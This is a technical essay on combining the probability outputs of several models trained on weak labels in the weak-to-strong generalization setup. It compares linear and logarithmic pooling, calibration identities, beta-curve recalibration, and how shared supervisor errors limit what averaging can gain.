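# Pooling several weakly supervised models: accuracy gained and calibration lost by averaging their probabilities

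## Supervisors, students, pools and calibration

Pooling combines several probabilities into one. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the practice of combining judgments to 1906, when Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was very close to the true weight. In machine learning, the judgments usually come from models, and since 2023 some researchers have trained such models on labels from a supervisor less capable than the models themselves. Pooling these models raises a problem that Galton's crowd did not have to the same degree, because the models all learned from the same flawed supervisor.

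Suppose a supervisor labels yes-or-no questions and is right 75% of the time, and five larger models train on its labels. On a new question, they give "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Someone who has only these five numbers and must report a single probability could take the plain average, which is 0.7. If the five estimates were based on separate evidence, four of them leaning towards "yes" would justify a probability well above 0.7. If all five models had learned the same mistake from the supervisor, even 0.7 might be too high.

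### The weak-to-strong setup

A weak label is a label from an unreliable supervisor, and a student is a model trained on such labels. Weak labels can be soft or hard. If a supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.62, the soft label is 0.62 and the hard label is only "yes", which doesn't show how close the probability was to 0.5.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set out the experiment that much later work has reused. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that went with it, gives the motive. People may one day have to supervise AI systems much more capable than themselves, and nobody could study that case directly, so a small model stands in for the person and a large model for the system. The experiment has three steps:

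1. Train the supervisor. The researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model (that is, train it further on one task) on true labels, using half of the dataset.
2. Train the student. The supervisor labels the other half, and a larger pretrained model fine-tunes on those labels alone.
3. Train a comparison model. The same large model fine-tunes on true labels, and its score serves as the ceiling.

For the language tasks the weak labels were soft. For chess puzzles they were hard: the single move that the supervisor rated most likely.

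The standard measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 75%, the student 84% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 9/15, or 0.6. The PGR is 0 if the student matches its supervisor, 1 if it matches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor. When the supervisor and ceiling are close, small changes in the student's accuracy change the PGR a lot. With a ceiling of 77%, for example, each percentage point the student gains raises the PGR by 0.5.

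Weak-to-strong generalization means a PGR above zero, and Burns and colleagues found it in nearly every setting they tried. They also gave two reasons why small models supervising large ones may work better than humans supervising future models. Large models have read a great deal of competent human text, so the right answers may be unusually easy to draw out of them. Future models may also imitate human errors more easily than today's large models imitate the errors of small ones. Researchers still use the setup. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report a PGR of 0.23 for the best of four methods that two of the researchers tuned by hand over seven days, and 0.97 for methods that a team of AI agents developed.

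### Two places to pool

Pooling can enter this setup at two points, and the results from one do not carry over to the other.

In one design, several supervisors label the training data for one student. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) describes the simplest version, in which the student's training loss is a weighted sum of its losses against each supervisor's label. With the usual cross-entropy loss, this amounts to training on the weighted average of the labels. If two of three equally weighted supervisors label an example "yes", the student's target probability for "yes" is 0.67. This design pools the labels before training, so only one model produces a probability at the end.

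The other design pools the answers of several students trained on the same weak labels. The opening case uses this design, as does one of the methods in Wen and colleagues' study. That method trains a student from each of 16 random seeds, drops the highest and lowest 15% of answers, and averages the rest on the log-odds scale, log(p/(1−p)). It reached a PGR of 0.93.

Averaging two supervisors' labels can remove some mistakes before any student trains on them, because the supervisors may be wrong about different questions. Five students of one supervisor have all trained on the same wrong labels, so averaging their predictions is less likely to remove those mistakes.

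*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) studies linear learners, meaning students whose predictions are a linear function of their training labels. Training one such student on a mixture of several supervisors' labels gives exactly the same predictions as training one student per supervisor and mixing the students' predictions, so it makes no difference whether pooling happens before or after training. This equivalence fails for ordinary fine-tuning of a neural network, which is not linear in the labels. The equivalence is also not a reason to pool several students trained by one supervisor. A fixed linear learner trained five times on identical labels produces the same student each time, so pooling gains nothing. With one supervisor, any gain has to come from differences between the students, such as random seeds, architectures or the order of the training data.

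### Four things a pool might beat

"The pool did better" can mean at least four things:

- It beat the supervisor that produced the labels.
- It beat the best single supervisor, where there were several to choose from.
- It beat the students in it, either their average or the best one.
- It beat a student trained on true labels.

Suppose the five students score 76%, 78%, 79%, 80% and 84%, and their pool scores 81%. The pool is more accurate than the supervisor (75%) and the average student (79.4%), but less accurate than the best student, the ceiling model (90%) and a second supervisor (83%) whose labels nobody used. If the students had instead learned the supervisor's errors and added some of their own, they might score between 70% and 73% and their pool 74%. That pool would be more accurate than every student but less accurate than the supervisor.

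Li and Cai prove a version of this for a student that can represent some patterns and not others. Such a student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In their example, the supervisors' average squared error of 5 has two components, of size 4 and 1, and a student trained on true labels would still have an error of 2. A weakly supervised student that inherits only the smaller component has an error of 2 + 1 = 3 and beats its supervisors, while one that inherits only the larger has an error of 2 + 4 = 6 and does worse than they do. The supervisors' error and the true-label student's error are the same in both cases, so knowing them isn't enough to tell whether the weakly supervised student will beat its supervisors.

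Outperforming one weak model is also easier than outperforming several combined. In *EnsemW2S* (2025), an ensemble of weak models performed about as well as the stronger student trained with weak supervision.

Two of the four comparisons, those with the best single student and with the ceiling, need some care. Identifying the best student takes true labels, and weak supervisors are used because true labels are scarce. Without them, one can only pick a student at random, which on average gets the average student's score. The ceiling is normally a single model trained on true labels. A pool of 16 students has the advantage of averaging over that model, which is unrelated to weak labels, and could in principle exceed a PGR of 1. A pool of 16 true-label students would be a fairer ceiling.

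### Calibration and the scores

All of this concerns how often an answer is right, but someone who acts on a probability also needs to be able to trust the number. A model is calibrated if a fraction p of the cases to which it gives probability p turn out true. The table shows two invented models that each answered 1,000 questions, 200 at each of five probabilities.

| Probability given to "yes" | Share that were "yes", model A | Share that were "yes", model B |
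|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Model A is overconfident because its probabilities are too close to 0 or 1, given how often the answer is "yes". Model B is underconfident because its probabilities are too close to the base rate, the overall share of "yes" answers (here one half).

"Turn out true" has to mean true according to the true labels, which is easy to get wrong with weak supervision. Suppose the supervisor mislabels one question in four at random. A student that has learned to predict the supervisor's labels perfectly will give 0.75 to a question whose answer is certainly "yes", because a quarter of such questions are labelled "no". Its probabilities are calibrated to the supervisor's labels and always fall on the correct side of one half, but they are badly underconfident about the truth.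 If the mistakes instead follow a pattern the student can learn, it will predict each label with near certainty but be right only 75% of the time, so it will be badly overconfident. Checking the student's probabilities against the weak labels would not distinguish either case from good calibration.

Three scores recur in the literature.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.01 if the answer is "yes" and 0.81 if it is "no". (Some papers add up the squared differences for both classes, which doubles every figure.)

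Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. An answer given a probability of 0.9 has a log loss of 0.11 if it is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. Log loss and the Brier score diverge near certainty. When the probability given to a wrong answer rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the Brier score rises only from 0.98 to 1.00, while log loss rises from 4.6 to 6.9.

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), we sort the answers into bins by probability, find the gap in each bin between the average probability and the observed frequency, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use the model's confidence in the class it picked. For yes-or-no questions, we can also use the probability of "yes", as in the table.

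Models A and B both have an ECE of 0.06, but one is overconfident and the other underconfident, and B answers 80% of questions correctly while A answers 68%. ECE might therefore stay the same after pooling even if overconfidence has turned into underconfidence. A model that answers 0.5 to every question has an ECE of zero on a balanced set, though its answers are useless. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that binned estimates are biased.

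Always predicting 0.5 does not earn a good Brier score or log loss, because both reward telling cases apart as well as calibration. Berta and colleagues split such scores in the standard way into calibration error, which can be removed by relabelling the probabilities, and refinement error, which remains after the best possible relabelling. Model A's Brier score of 0.210 consists of 0.005 calibration error and 0.205 refinement error, and model B's 0.138 consists of 0.005 and 0.133. Nearly all of the difference between the two models is refinement error.

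Accuracy can therefore rise while calibration gets worse. Accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 a probability falls, so moving every 0.8 to 0.99 doesn't change it. During one stretch of training an image classifier, Guo and colleagues saw the test error fall from 29% to 27% while the log loss on the same test images worsened. They argue that once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by pushing its probabilities closer to 0 and 1, which makes it overconfident on new examples. Students are pretrained models that have been fine-tuned, and according to Berta and colleagues, large models often come out of pretraining well calibrated but tend to lose that calibration during fine-tuning.

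A common fix for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which divides the model's log-probabilities by one fitted number. For a yes-or-no question, this scales the log-odds without moving any probability across one half, so accuracy stays the same. Fitting the number properly requires some true labels.

### The linear and logarithmic pools

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the members' probabilities:

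p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The weights add up to 1. With equal weights the five answers give (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4)/5 = 0.70.

The logarithmic pool takes the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities of "yes", does the same for "no", and rescales the two so that they sum to one. For yes-or-no questions this is the same as averaging the log-odds:

log(p/(1−p)) = w₁ log(p₁/(1−p₁)) + … + wₙ log(pₙ/(1−pₙ))

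The calculation is easiest in odds. The five answers correspond to odds of 9, 4, 4, 1.5 and 0.667. Their product is 144, and its fifth root is 2.70. Odds of 2.70 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.73.

The two results are close because none of the five probabilities is extreme. If the 0.9 were 0.999, the linear pool would rise only to 0.72, while the logarithmic pool would rise to 0.87. A single probability of exactly 0 or 1 fixes the logarithmic pool at that value.

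Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, showed that the linear pool pairs naturally with the Brier score and the logarithmic pool with log loss. In each pairing, the pool improves on its members' average score by the same amount whatever the answer is. If the answer is "yes", the five students have an average Brier score of 0.122 and the linear pool scores 0.090; if it is "no", the figures are 0.522 and 0.490. The gain is 0.032 in both cases. The logarithmic pool's gain in log loss is likewise 0.081 for either answer. A pool's gain over the average student on its matching score therefore follows from arithmetic and doesn't need an experiment to establish it. The pool is not guaranteed to beat the best student, however. If the answer is "yes", the student that said 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.01, far better than either pool.

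Multiplying the five odds without taking the root gives a very different number, 144 to 1, or 0.993. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out when such rules are correct. Multiplying odds is right when the members are calibrated, start from even odds and have independent evidence, which students of one supervisor are unlikely to have. Averaging probabilities is right when exactly one member's view applies and nobody knows which. Averaging log-odds is right when, among other cases, all the members repeat the same evidence. In the opening case all three rules answer "yes", with a probability of 0.70 from averaging probabilities, 0.73 from averaging log-odds and 0.993 from multiplying odds. An experiment that scored only accuracy, or a PGR computed from accuracy, would not distinguish them on this question.

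## Theory: what averaging does to calibration

In the opening case, averaging the five students' probabilities gave a Brier score 0.032 better than the students' average score, whichever answer was right. It also made the combined forecast less confident than the students were, by 0.032 on the same scale. The two amounts are always equal, so whether the pool is well calibrated depends on how confident its members were and how much they disagree.

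### An identity for the Brier score

Suppose that p is the correct probability of an event. The Brier score of p is then (1 − p)² with probability p, and p² with probability 1 − p, which averages out at p(1 − p). A correct forecast of 0.8 scores 0.16 on average, and a correct forecast of 0.99 scores about 0.01. Overconfidence is the amount by which the actual score is worse than this implied score:

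O(p) = E[(p − Y)²] − E[p(1 − p)]

Here Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and E is the average over all questions. Model A in the earlier table has an actual score of 0.210 and an implied score of 0.170, so its O is +0.040. Model B has an actual score of 0.138 and the same implied score, so its O is −0.032. Both models had an expected calibration error of 0.06, but the sign of O shows which way each is wrong.

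A calibrated forecaster has an O of zero, but a miscalibrated one can too. If someone answers 0.5 to every question, their actual and implied scores are both 0.25, even if the event happens 90% of the time. Overconfidence on some questions can also cancel underconfidence on others.

Now take the plain average p̄ of the members' probabilities on one question, and let v be the variance of those probabilities around p̄. The mean of some squares equals the square of their mean plus their variance, and this gives two results:

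(p̄ − Y)² = average of (pᵢ − Y)² − v

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + v

The pool's actual score is better than the members' average by v, and its implied score is worse by v. Subtracting one line from the other and averaging over questions gives the identity, in which the disagreement V is the average of v:

O(pool) = average O of the members − 2V

In the opening case v is 0.032. The students' implied scores average 0.178, and the pool's is 0.210.

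The identity is algebraic, so it assumes nothing about whether the members are independent or what they learned from. It also holds for unequal weights if the averages and the variance use the same weights. If the members are calibrated, the pool's O is −2V, so any disagreement makes it underconfident. If each member has an O of +0.04 and V is 0.02, the pool's O is zero. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) uses a related result to explain that linear pools do so well in practice because the forecasts people feed into them are often overconfident.

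V can be computed from the members' predictions alone, so one can tell how far averaging has lowered the confidence without true labels. Those labels are needed to find the starting point, which is the members' average O.

With weak labels, O before averaging could take almost any value. The student whose supervisor mislabels one question in four at random gives 0.75 to answers that are certain, so its actual score is 0.0625, its implied score is 0.1875, and its O is −0.125. Pooling several such students can only increase their underconfidence. The student that has learned its supervisor's systematic mistakes, and is nearly certain but right 75% of the time, has an O of about +0.25. Averaging would bring that to zero if V were 0.125, which for nearly certain students means an even split on half of all questions. But students that have learned the same mistakes hardly disagree, so their pool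 stays about as overconfident as they are.

### Two forecasters

A small example shows where the underconfidence comes from. An event has a base rate of one half. Two forecasters each see a signal that is right 80% of the time, and the signals are independent given the outcome. Each forecaster gives the event a probability of 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the signal, and is perfectly calibrated.

| What they say | Share of questions | Linear or logarithmic pool | How often the event happens |
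|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.8 | 34% | 0.80 | 94% |
| One 0.8, one 0.2 | 32% | 0.50 | 50% |
| Both 0.2 | 34% | 0.20 | 6% |

When both models assign a probability of 0.8, each model's signal alone gives odds of 4 to 1. Together, the two signals give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. Both pools still give 0.8, because the average of two equal numbers is that same number on any scale.

The forecasters disagree on 32% of questions, and on those each is 0.3 from their mean, so V is 0.32 × 0.09 = 0.0288. Each forecaster alone has a Brier score of 0.16. The pool scores 0.1312, which is better by 0.0288, but its implied score is 0.1888, so its O is 0.1312 − 0.1888 = −0.0576, or −2V. Reporting 0.94 and 0.06 where the pool gives 0.8 and 0.2 would lower the score to 0.1176, so plain averaging gets about two thirds of the available improvement.

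Pooling doesn't change accuracy here. Each forecaster is right 80% of the time, and so is the pool if a coin toss settles ties. A third forecaster with a separate signal would raise the pool's accuracy to 90% but also increase its miscalibration. With n such forecasters, V is 0.0576 × (1 − 1/n). As n grows very large, the pooled probability always falls on the correct side of one half, but when the event is certain to happen, the linear pool settles at only 0.68 and the logarithmic pool at 0.70.

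If both forecasters instead see the same signal, they always agree and V is zero. The event happens in 80% of the cases where both say 0.8, so the pooled forecast is already calibrated. Sharpening it to 0.94, as if the two forecasts were independent evidence, raises the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.18.

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, describes the same problem in medicine. If one person in a thousand has a disease, and a positive test is ten times as likely in someone who has it, a positive result raises the probability to about 1%. A second positive would raise it to about 9% if the tests were independent. But 9% is too high if the second test tends to give a false positive whenever the first does.

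Models can disagree because of noise as well as because they have separate evidence, so disagreement alone does not show which case applies. Suppose two models learn the same signal, and training adds an independent random error to each model's probability, with mean zero and variance 0.01. The noise makes each model overconfident, with an O of +0.02. V for the two is 0.005, so the pool's O is +0.01, and it shrinks to zero as the number of models grows. Averaging is right here, and sharpening the result would be a mistake. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) distinguishes reducing measurement error, which averaging does well, from combining information from people who know different things, which it does badly.

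### The theorems

Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, proved the first general result, which covers forecasts of a number such as tomorrow's temperature. Such a forecast is a probability distribution, and it is calibrated if the outcome falls below its 10% point 10% of the time, below its 20% point 20% of the time, and so on. If two different forecasts are calibrated in this sense, any weighted average that gives some weight to both is not calibrated.

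Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved the counterpart for event probabilities. Any weighted average of two or more distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness, meaning it stays too close to the base rate. This case also follows from the identity, because a calibrated pool would have an O of zero, but a pool of calibrated members has an O of −2V, which is negative if the members ever differ.

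Gneiting and Ranjan described the direction of the error more fully in a later paper, which covers forecasts of both numbers and events. A linear pool is at least as spread out as its least spread-out member. If every member is already too spread out, no choice of weights can fix the pool, so reweighting is the wrong way to correct an underconfident pool.

The proofs that an average is miscalibrated require calibrated members, or at least members with the right spread, while the lower limit on the pool's spread holds for any members. All of these results require weights chosen before seeing the forecasts. They don't cover the median or a trimmed mean, where a forecast's weight depends on where it falls among the others. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017) studies any rule whose result lies strictly between the lowest and highest forecast whenever the members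 disagree. That includes medians in most cases, trimmed means and averages of log-odds. Satopää calls a pool efficient if it uses all the information in the reported forecasts, and shows that no such rule is efficient if the members are calibrated and each has a finite amount of information.

The word "strictly" matters because the right answer can equal one of the forecasts. In Satopää's counterexample, two forecasters estimate the probability that a fair die lands even. One knows only whether the roll is a 1, and says 0 if it is and 3/5 if it isn't. The other knows only whether it is a 6, and says 1 if it is and 2/5 if it isn't. When the roll is a 1, the forecasts are 0 and 2/5, and the right answer is 0. The linear pool gives 0.2, while the logarithmic pool gives 0 and is right for every roll of this die. Satopää also constructs a case with infinitely detailed information in which the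 best answer lies strictly between the forecasts, but dismisses it as physically impossible because the observable universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits.

Showing that a pool is inefficient is a weaker result than showing that it is miscalibrated. Satopää's general theorem does not rule out that a median or an average of log-odds is calibrated in some setting; it shows only that such a pool would then leave information unused. He proves that the fixed-weight arithmetic mean is both inefficient and miscalibrated.

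He also shows that averaging underweights private information, rather than overcounting shared information as people often say. Suppose that each of two experts forecasts the sum of a common piece of evidence and a private one. The average then contains the common piece at full strength and each private piece at half strength. A decision-maker who sees only the two forecasts cannot separate the pieces. If the common and private parts are equally large, the best linear rule gives each forecast a weight of 2/3. This overcounts the shared evidence, at 4/3 of its proper weight, but the result is more accurate than the average because private evidence gets 2/3 of its proper weight instead of half. On this account, a plain average worked well for Galton's crowd because everybody was looking at the same ox.

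Students of one supervisor share much of their information, so they are more like the crowd at the fair than like two experts with separate files. The theorems are therefore less worrying for these students than they sound. However, the students may also share errors, and the theorems assume that all the shared information is sound.

Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, extends the identity beyond yes-or-no questions to a family of scores that includes the Brier score for any number of classes and the standard scores for forecasts of one or several quantities. He defines overconfidence as above, as the actual score minus the implied one. For every score in the family, the pool scores better than its members do on average, by the amount of their disagreement. If each member's O is zero, the pool is underconfident by twice the average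 disagreement, even if the members aren't fully calibrated. Log loss is outside the family because its associated distance is not symmetric.

Krüger also shows that equal weights are the best fixed weights if all members score equally well on average and every pair is equally far apart on average. Students that differ only in their random seed meet both conditions, so there is no reason to estimate weights for them.

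### Choosing between the two pools

The two-forecaster example gave no reason to prefer one pool over the other. They come apart when the members' probabilities lie far from each other, as in these cases with equal weights:

| Members' probabilities | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.02, 0.7 and 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The third row shows that the linear and logarithmic pools can pick different classes. With two equally weighted members and two classes, they always pick the same one. With three members, or more than two classes, one very confident member can change the class the logarithmic pool picks without changing the linear pool's. The choice of rule can therefore affect an experiment's results even if it measures only accuracy.

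The linear and logarithmic pools are both central points among the members, but they use different measures of distance. The linear pool minimizes the average squared distance to the members. It also minimizes the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the members to the pool. The KL divergence from a to b is the expected extra log loss from reporting b when a is correct, so this average is the pool's expected extra log loss if a randomly chosen member is correct. The logarithmic pool minimizes the average divergence from the pool to the members, which is the members' average extra log loss if the pool is correct. If any member gives zero probability to an outcome, the logarithmic pool must also give it zero, because otherwise this average would be infinite.

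Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, argue for the logarithmic pool using the example in the first row of the table. If the member that gives 0.001 is calibrated, it must have very strong evidence, while the member that gives 0.5 has none either way. A pooled probability of 0.25 discards most of that evidence. In their second example, one expert gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%, and another gives 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. If each expert has found strong evidence against a different outcome, the third outcome should be nearly certain. The logarithmic pool gives it 94.6%, and the linear pool only 50%.

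The logarithmic pool also gives the same result whether new evidence arrives before or after pooling. Suppose two members give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and new evidence multiplies the odds of "yes" by 4. The logarithmic pool gives 0.92 in either order, while the linear pool gives 0.90 if we pool first and 0.89 if we update first. The difference is small here, but the property is useful when students trained on a balanced set of questions are used where "yes" is rare, because one can correct for the new base rate before or after pooling.

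However, the logarithmic pool can give an outcome a different probability when the other outcomes are merged. Suppose each expert in the example above reports only the probabilities of the third outcome and of "anything else". Both experts still give the third outcome 49.98%, but their logarithmic pool now gives it 49.98% too, down from 94.6%. The linear pool gives 49.98% either way. If the two figures of 0.04% reflect real evidence, the change is not a defect, because merging discards that evidence and the pool should change. If they are artefacts of training, the 94.6% was not justified even before merging.

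A very wrong member also does much less damage to the linear pool than to the logarithmic pool. With n equally weighted members, the linear pool's log loss can exceed the best member's by at most log n, which is 1.61 for five members. The logarithmic pool has no such limit. Suppose one of two members gives a probability of two in a billion to something that then happens, and the other gives one half. The logarithmic pool gives it 0.000045, for a log loss of 10, compared with 0.69 for the second member and 1.39 for the linear pool. Neyman and Roughgarden use an example of this kind to show that no method can safely learn weights for a logarithmic pool from past results if the members can be arbitrarily wrong.

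They avoid this problem by assuming that the members are calibrated, or at least never understate a probability by more than a constant factor. Under this assumption, their method's total excess loss, compared with the best fixed weights in hindsight, grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of questions. They defend the assumption by citing work in which neural networks trained on log loss were calibrated. The assumption fits students trained on weak labels poorly, because a student that has learned a systematic mistake gives the truth almost no probability on every question where the mistake applies.

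When one member gives an event a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.5, the logarithmic pool has a lower expected log loss than the linear pool only if the event happens in fewer than about 11% of such cases. If it happens in one case in twenty, the confident member is badly overconfident, but the logarithmic pool is still better. The linear pool is better if it happens in one case in eight.

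The other argument for the linear pool is its record. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, call the equally weighted average the most popular way to combine expert forecasts, while citing proofs that it is underconfident. Wang and colleagues report that simple averages often beat weighting schemes that should in theory be better, which forecasters call the forecast combination puzzle. In the M4 forecasting competition, an equally weighted combination came third on the yearly series. But most of this record concerns forecasts of a single number, with no stated confidence to check, so it is good evidence for equal weights but rather little evidence for averaging probabilities instead of log-odds.

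The linear pool seems the safer default for students whose confidence nobody has checked, and the logarithmic pool seems better once a check against true labels has shown that their extreme probabilities are reliable. Neither corrects the underconfidence that arises when members have separate evidence.

### Repairing the linear pool

Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to keep the linear pool and pass its result through a curve:

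p = B(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ)

B is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution with positive shape parameters α and β. It rises from B(0) = 0 to B(1) = 1. When α = β = 1, B is a straight line and leaves the linear pool unchanged. When α and β are equal and greater than 1, B is S-shaped and moves probabilities away from one half.

For the two forecasters with separate signals, α = β = 3 is almost exactly right. The curve is then B(x) = 10x³ − 15x⁴ + 6x⁵, which turns 0.8 into 0.942, 0.5 into 0.5 and 0.2 into 0.058. The true frequencies are 0.941, 0.5 and 0.059. For the two forecasters who see the same signal, the right setting is α = β = 1, and the S-shaped curve would harm calibration, as any other sharpening would.

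Unequal values of α and β move the point that the curve leaves unchanged, which matters when the base rate is not one half. Satopää and Ungar give an example in which it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. Moving that forecast towards the nearer extreme would push it down to the base rate and past it, but the forecasters evidently have some reason to expect rain, so it should go up. If two forecasters had separate evidence and each said 30%, the correct combined probability would be 42%.

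Gneiting and Ranjan showed that, whatever the members' spread, some setting of the beta curve gives the pool the right spread, which reweighting cannot do. Having the right spread is a weaker property than full calibration. The method requires estimating α, β and the weights from past outcomes, which for weakly supervised students have to be true labels. A curve fitted to the weak labels will make the pool agree with the supervisor's frequencies, mistakes included. Multiplying the pool's log-odds by a factor, the method that forecasting tournaments made popular, also requires true labels.

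The beta-transformed pool is still less common than the plain one, according to *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025). The beta transform has only two shape parameters, which limits the calibration errors it can correct. *Bayesian Nonparametric Calibration and Combination of Predictive Distributions* (2015) replaces the single beta curve with a mixture of several, which can correct more complicated errors.

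The identity implies another limitation of a fixed curve. The pool's underconfidence depends on V, and members may disagree much more in some periods, or on some kinds of question, than on others. A curve fitted to the whole record corrects for the average disagreement, so it is nearly always wrong when disagreement is above or below that average.

Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, let the curve change over time. They work with forecasts of numbers and compare the beta curve with a spline, a more flexible curve made of joined pieces. For each, they try three ways of setting the parameters. The first fits a static curve to all past outcomes, weighted equally. The second, a filter, adjusts the curve after every outcome in the direction that would have improved the latest forecast. The third adds a small neural network that uses the shape of the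 current pooled forecast, such as its width and asymmetry, so it can change the correction before the outcome is known.

They also prove that none of these methods can improve expected log loss by more than the pool's miscalibration, measured as a KL divergence. If a pool is nearly calibrated, there is almost nothing to gain, and an error in estimating the curve can easily increase the loss by more than the possible improvement.

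In simulations with 20 forecasters, the static curve beat the filter in six of seven scenarios. Whenever the miscalibration stayed constant, its log loss was lower by 0.015 to 0.022 per period. The filter won only when the forecasters switched between close agreement and wide disagreement. The pool was too narrow in one state and too wide in the other, and because these errors cancelled over the whole record, the static curve made almost no correction. In that scenario, the filter's log loss was lower by 0.072 with the spline and 0.091 with the beta curve. For the version with the network, the margins were 0.094 and 0.118.

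The network has an advantage because it responds sooner. When the forecasters began to disagree, its improvement over the raw pool jumped to about 0.2 in the first period, while the improvements from the filter and the static curve stayed near zero for at least 30 periods. Wider disagreement appears in the forecasts immediately but affects the track record only later. A pooled answer to a yes-or-no question is a single number, so it has no shape to examine, but the variance among the members' answers could reveal disagreement instead. Wu and Griffin did not test that case.

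On real data the gains were modest. Their pools of exchange-rate forecasts were close to calibrated for most of nine currencies, and no method improved the log score significantly. The static spline worsened it by about 0.04 a month for two of the currencies. A pool of four inflation models was clearly miscalibrated, failing three calibration tests under every setting, and all six methods corrected this by those tests. The static beta curve, which has two parameters, improved the log score by 0.032. The static spline, which had 13 parameters to estimate from at most 150 outcomes, lowered it by 0.045. Neither change was statistically significant. The static beta curve is a sensible first choice for recalibrating a pool with only a hundred or so true labels.

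## Theory: which errors cancel when students share a supervisor

Averaging students' probabilities can't remove a mistake that all the students make, so a pool's gain over a single student depends on how much of their error they share. Recalibrating the pool changes its confidence but can't remove a shared mistake either.

A student's error on a question is the difference between its probability and the correct one. It has a shared part, which is the same for every student, and a private part, which is unrelated to the other students' private parts. Suppose that each student's error has variance σ² across questions, and that the errors of any two students have correlation ρ. The shared part then has variance ρσ² and the private part (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging n students keeps the shared part whole and divides the variance of the private part by n:

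variance of the pool's error = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The table gives the share of one student's error variance that remains after averaging.

| Students in the pool | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | 36% | 68% | 92% |
| 10 | 28% | 64% | 91% |
| Infinitely many | 20% | 60% | 90% |

If the students' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging ten students leaves 64% of a single student's error variance, and adding more can never bring it below 60%. Adding a second student achieves half of the possible reduction, whatever the correlation. An error that is the same on every question, such as a general lean towards "yes", has no variance and passes into the pool unchanged.

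The same formula applies to random forests, which average many decision trees. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the data and may use only a random selection of the input variables at each step. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *When do Random Forests work?*, restate a result they credit to Hastie and colleagues: with many trees, the forest's variance is about the correlation between two trees times the variance of one tree, while its bias is that of a single tree. In their simulations, restricting the variables made the trees less correlated at every noise level but raised the squared bias in every scenario except one. The restriction helped mainly on noisy data, where variance was the larger problem.

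Making students differ can also raise the pool's error, even as it lowers the correlation between them, if their private errors grow too much. Suppose the shared part of their error has variance 0.03 and the private part 0.02, so a pool of ten has an error variance of 0.032. If each student trains on fewer examples and its private variance doubles to 0.04, the correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.43, but the pool's error variance rises to 0.034.

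Disagreement between the students, V, equals (1 − ρ)σ²(1 − 1/n), so it measures only the private part of their errors. If ten students have an error variance of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.6, and ten others have an error variance of 0.02 and no correlation, V is 0.018 in both groups. Someone without true labels therefore can't use disagreement to tell the groups apart, even though averaging the students' predictions gives an error variance of 0.032 in the first group and 0.002 in the second.

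### Where shared and private errors come from

For students of one supervisor, the main sources of error divide roughly as follows.

| Source of error | Shared or private |
|---|---|
| Random seed and order of the training data | Private |
| Chance errors in the weak labels | Shared if the students train on the same examples, private if they train on separate subsets |
| Pretraining and architecture | Shared by students built from the same pretrained model, partly private otherwise |
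| The supervisor's systematic mistakes | Shared by all students that can learn them |

Giving each student its own subset of the data makes errors private, but it gains less than one would expect from the table because each student learns from fewer labels. Suppose the supervisor flips each label with 20% probability, and the training data contain 100 questions of some type. The share of flipped labels among those 100 will typically differ from 20% by about 4 percentage points, and every student trained on all of them learns from the same deviation. If the questions are split into five separate groups of 20, each student's share typically differs from 20% by about 9 points. These deviations are independent, so averaging the five students reduces the typical deviation to about 4 points, the same as for one student trained on all 100 questions.

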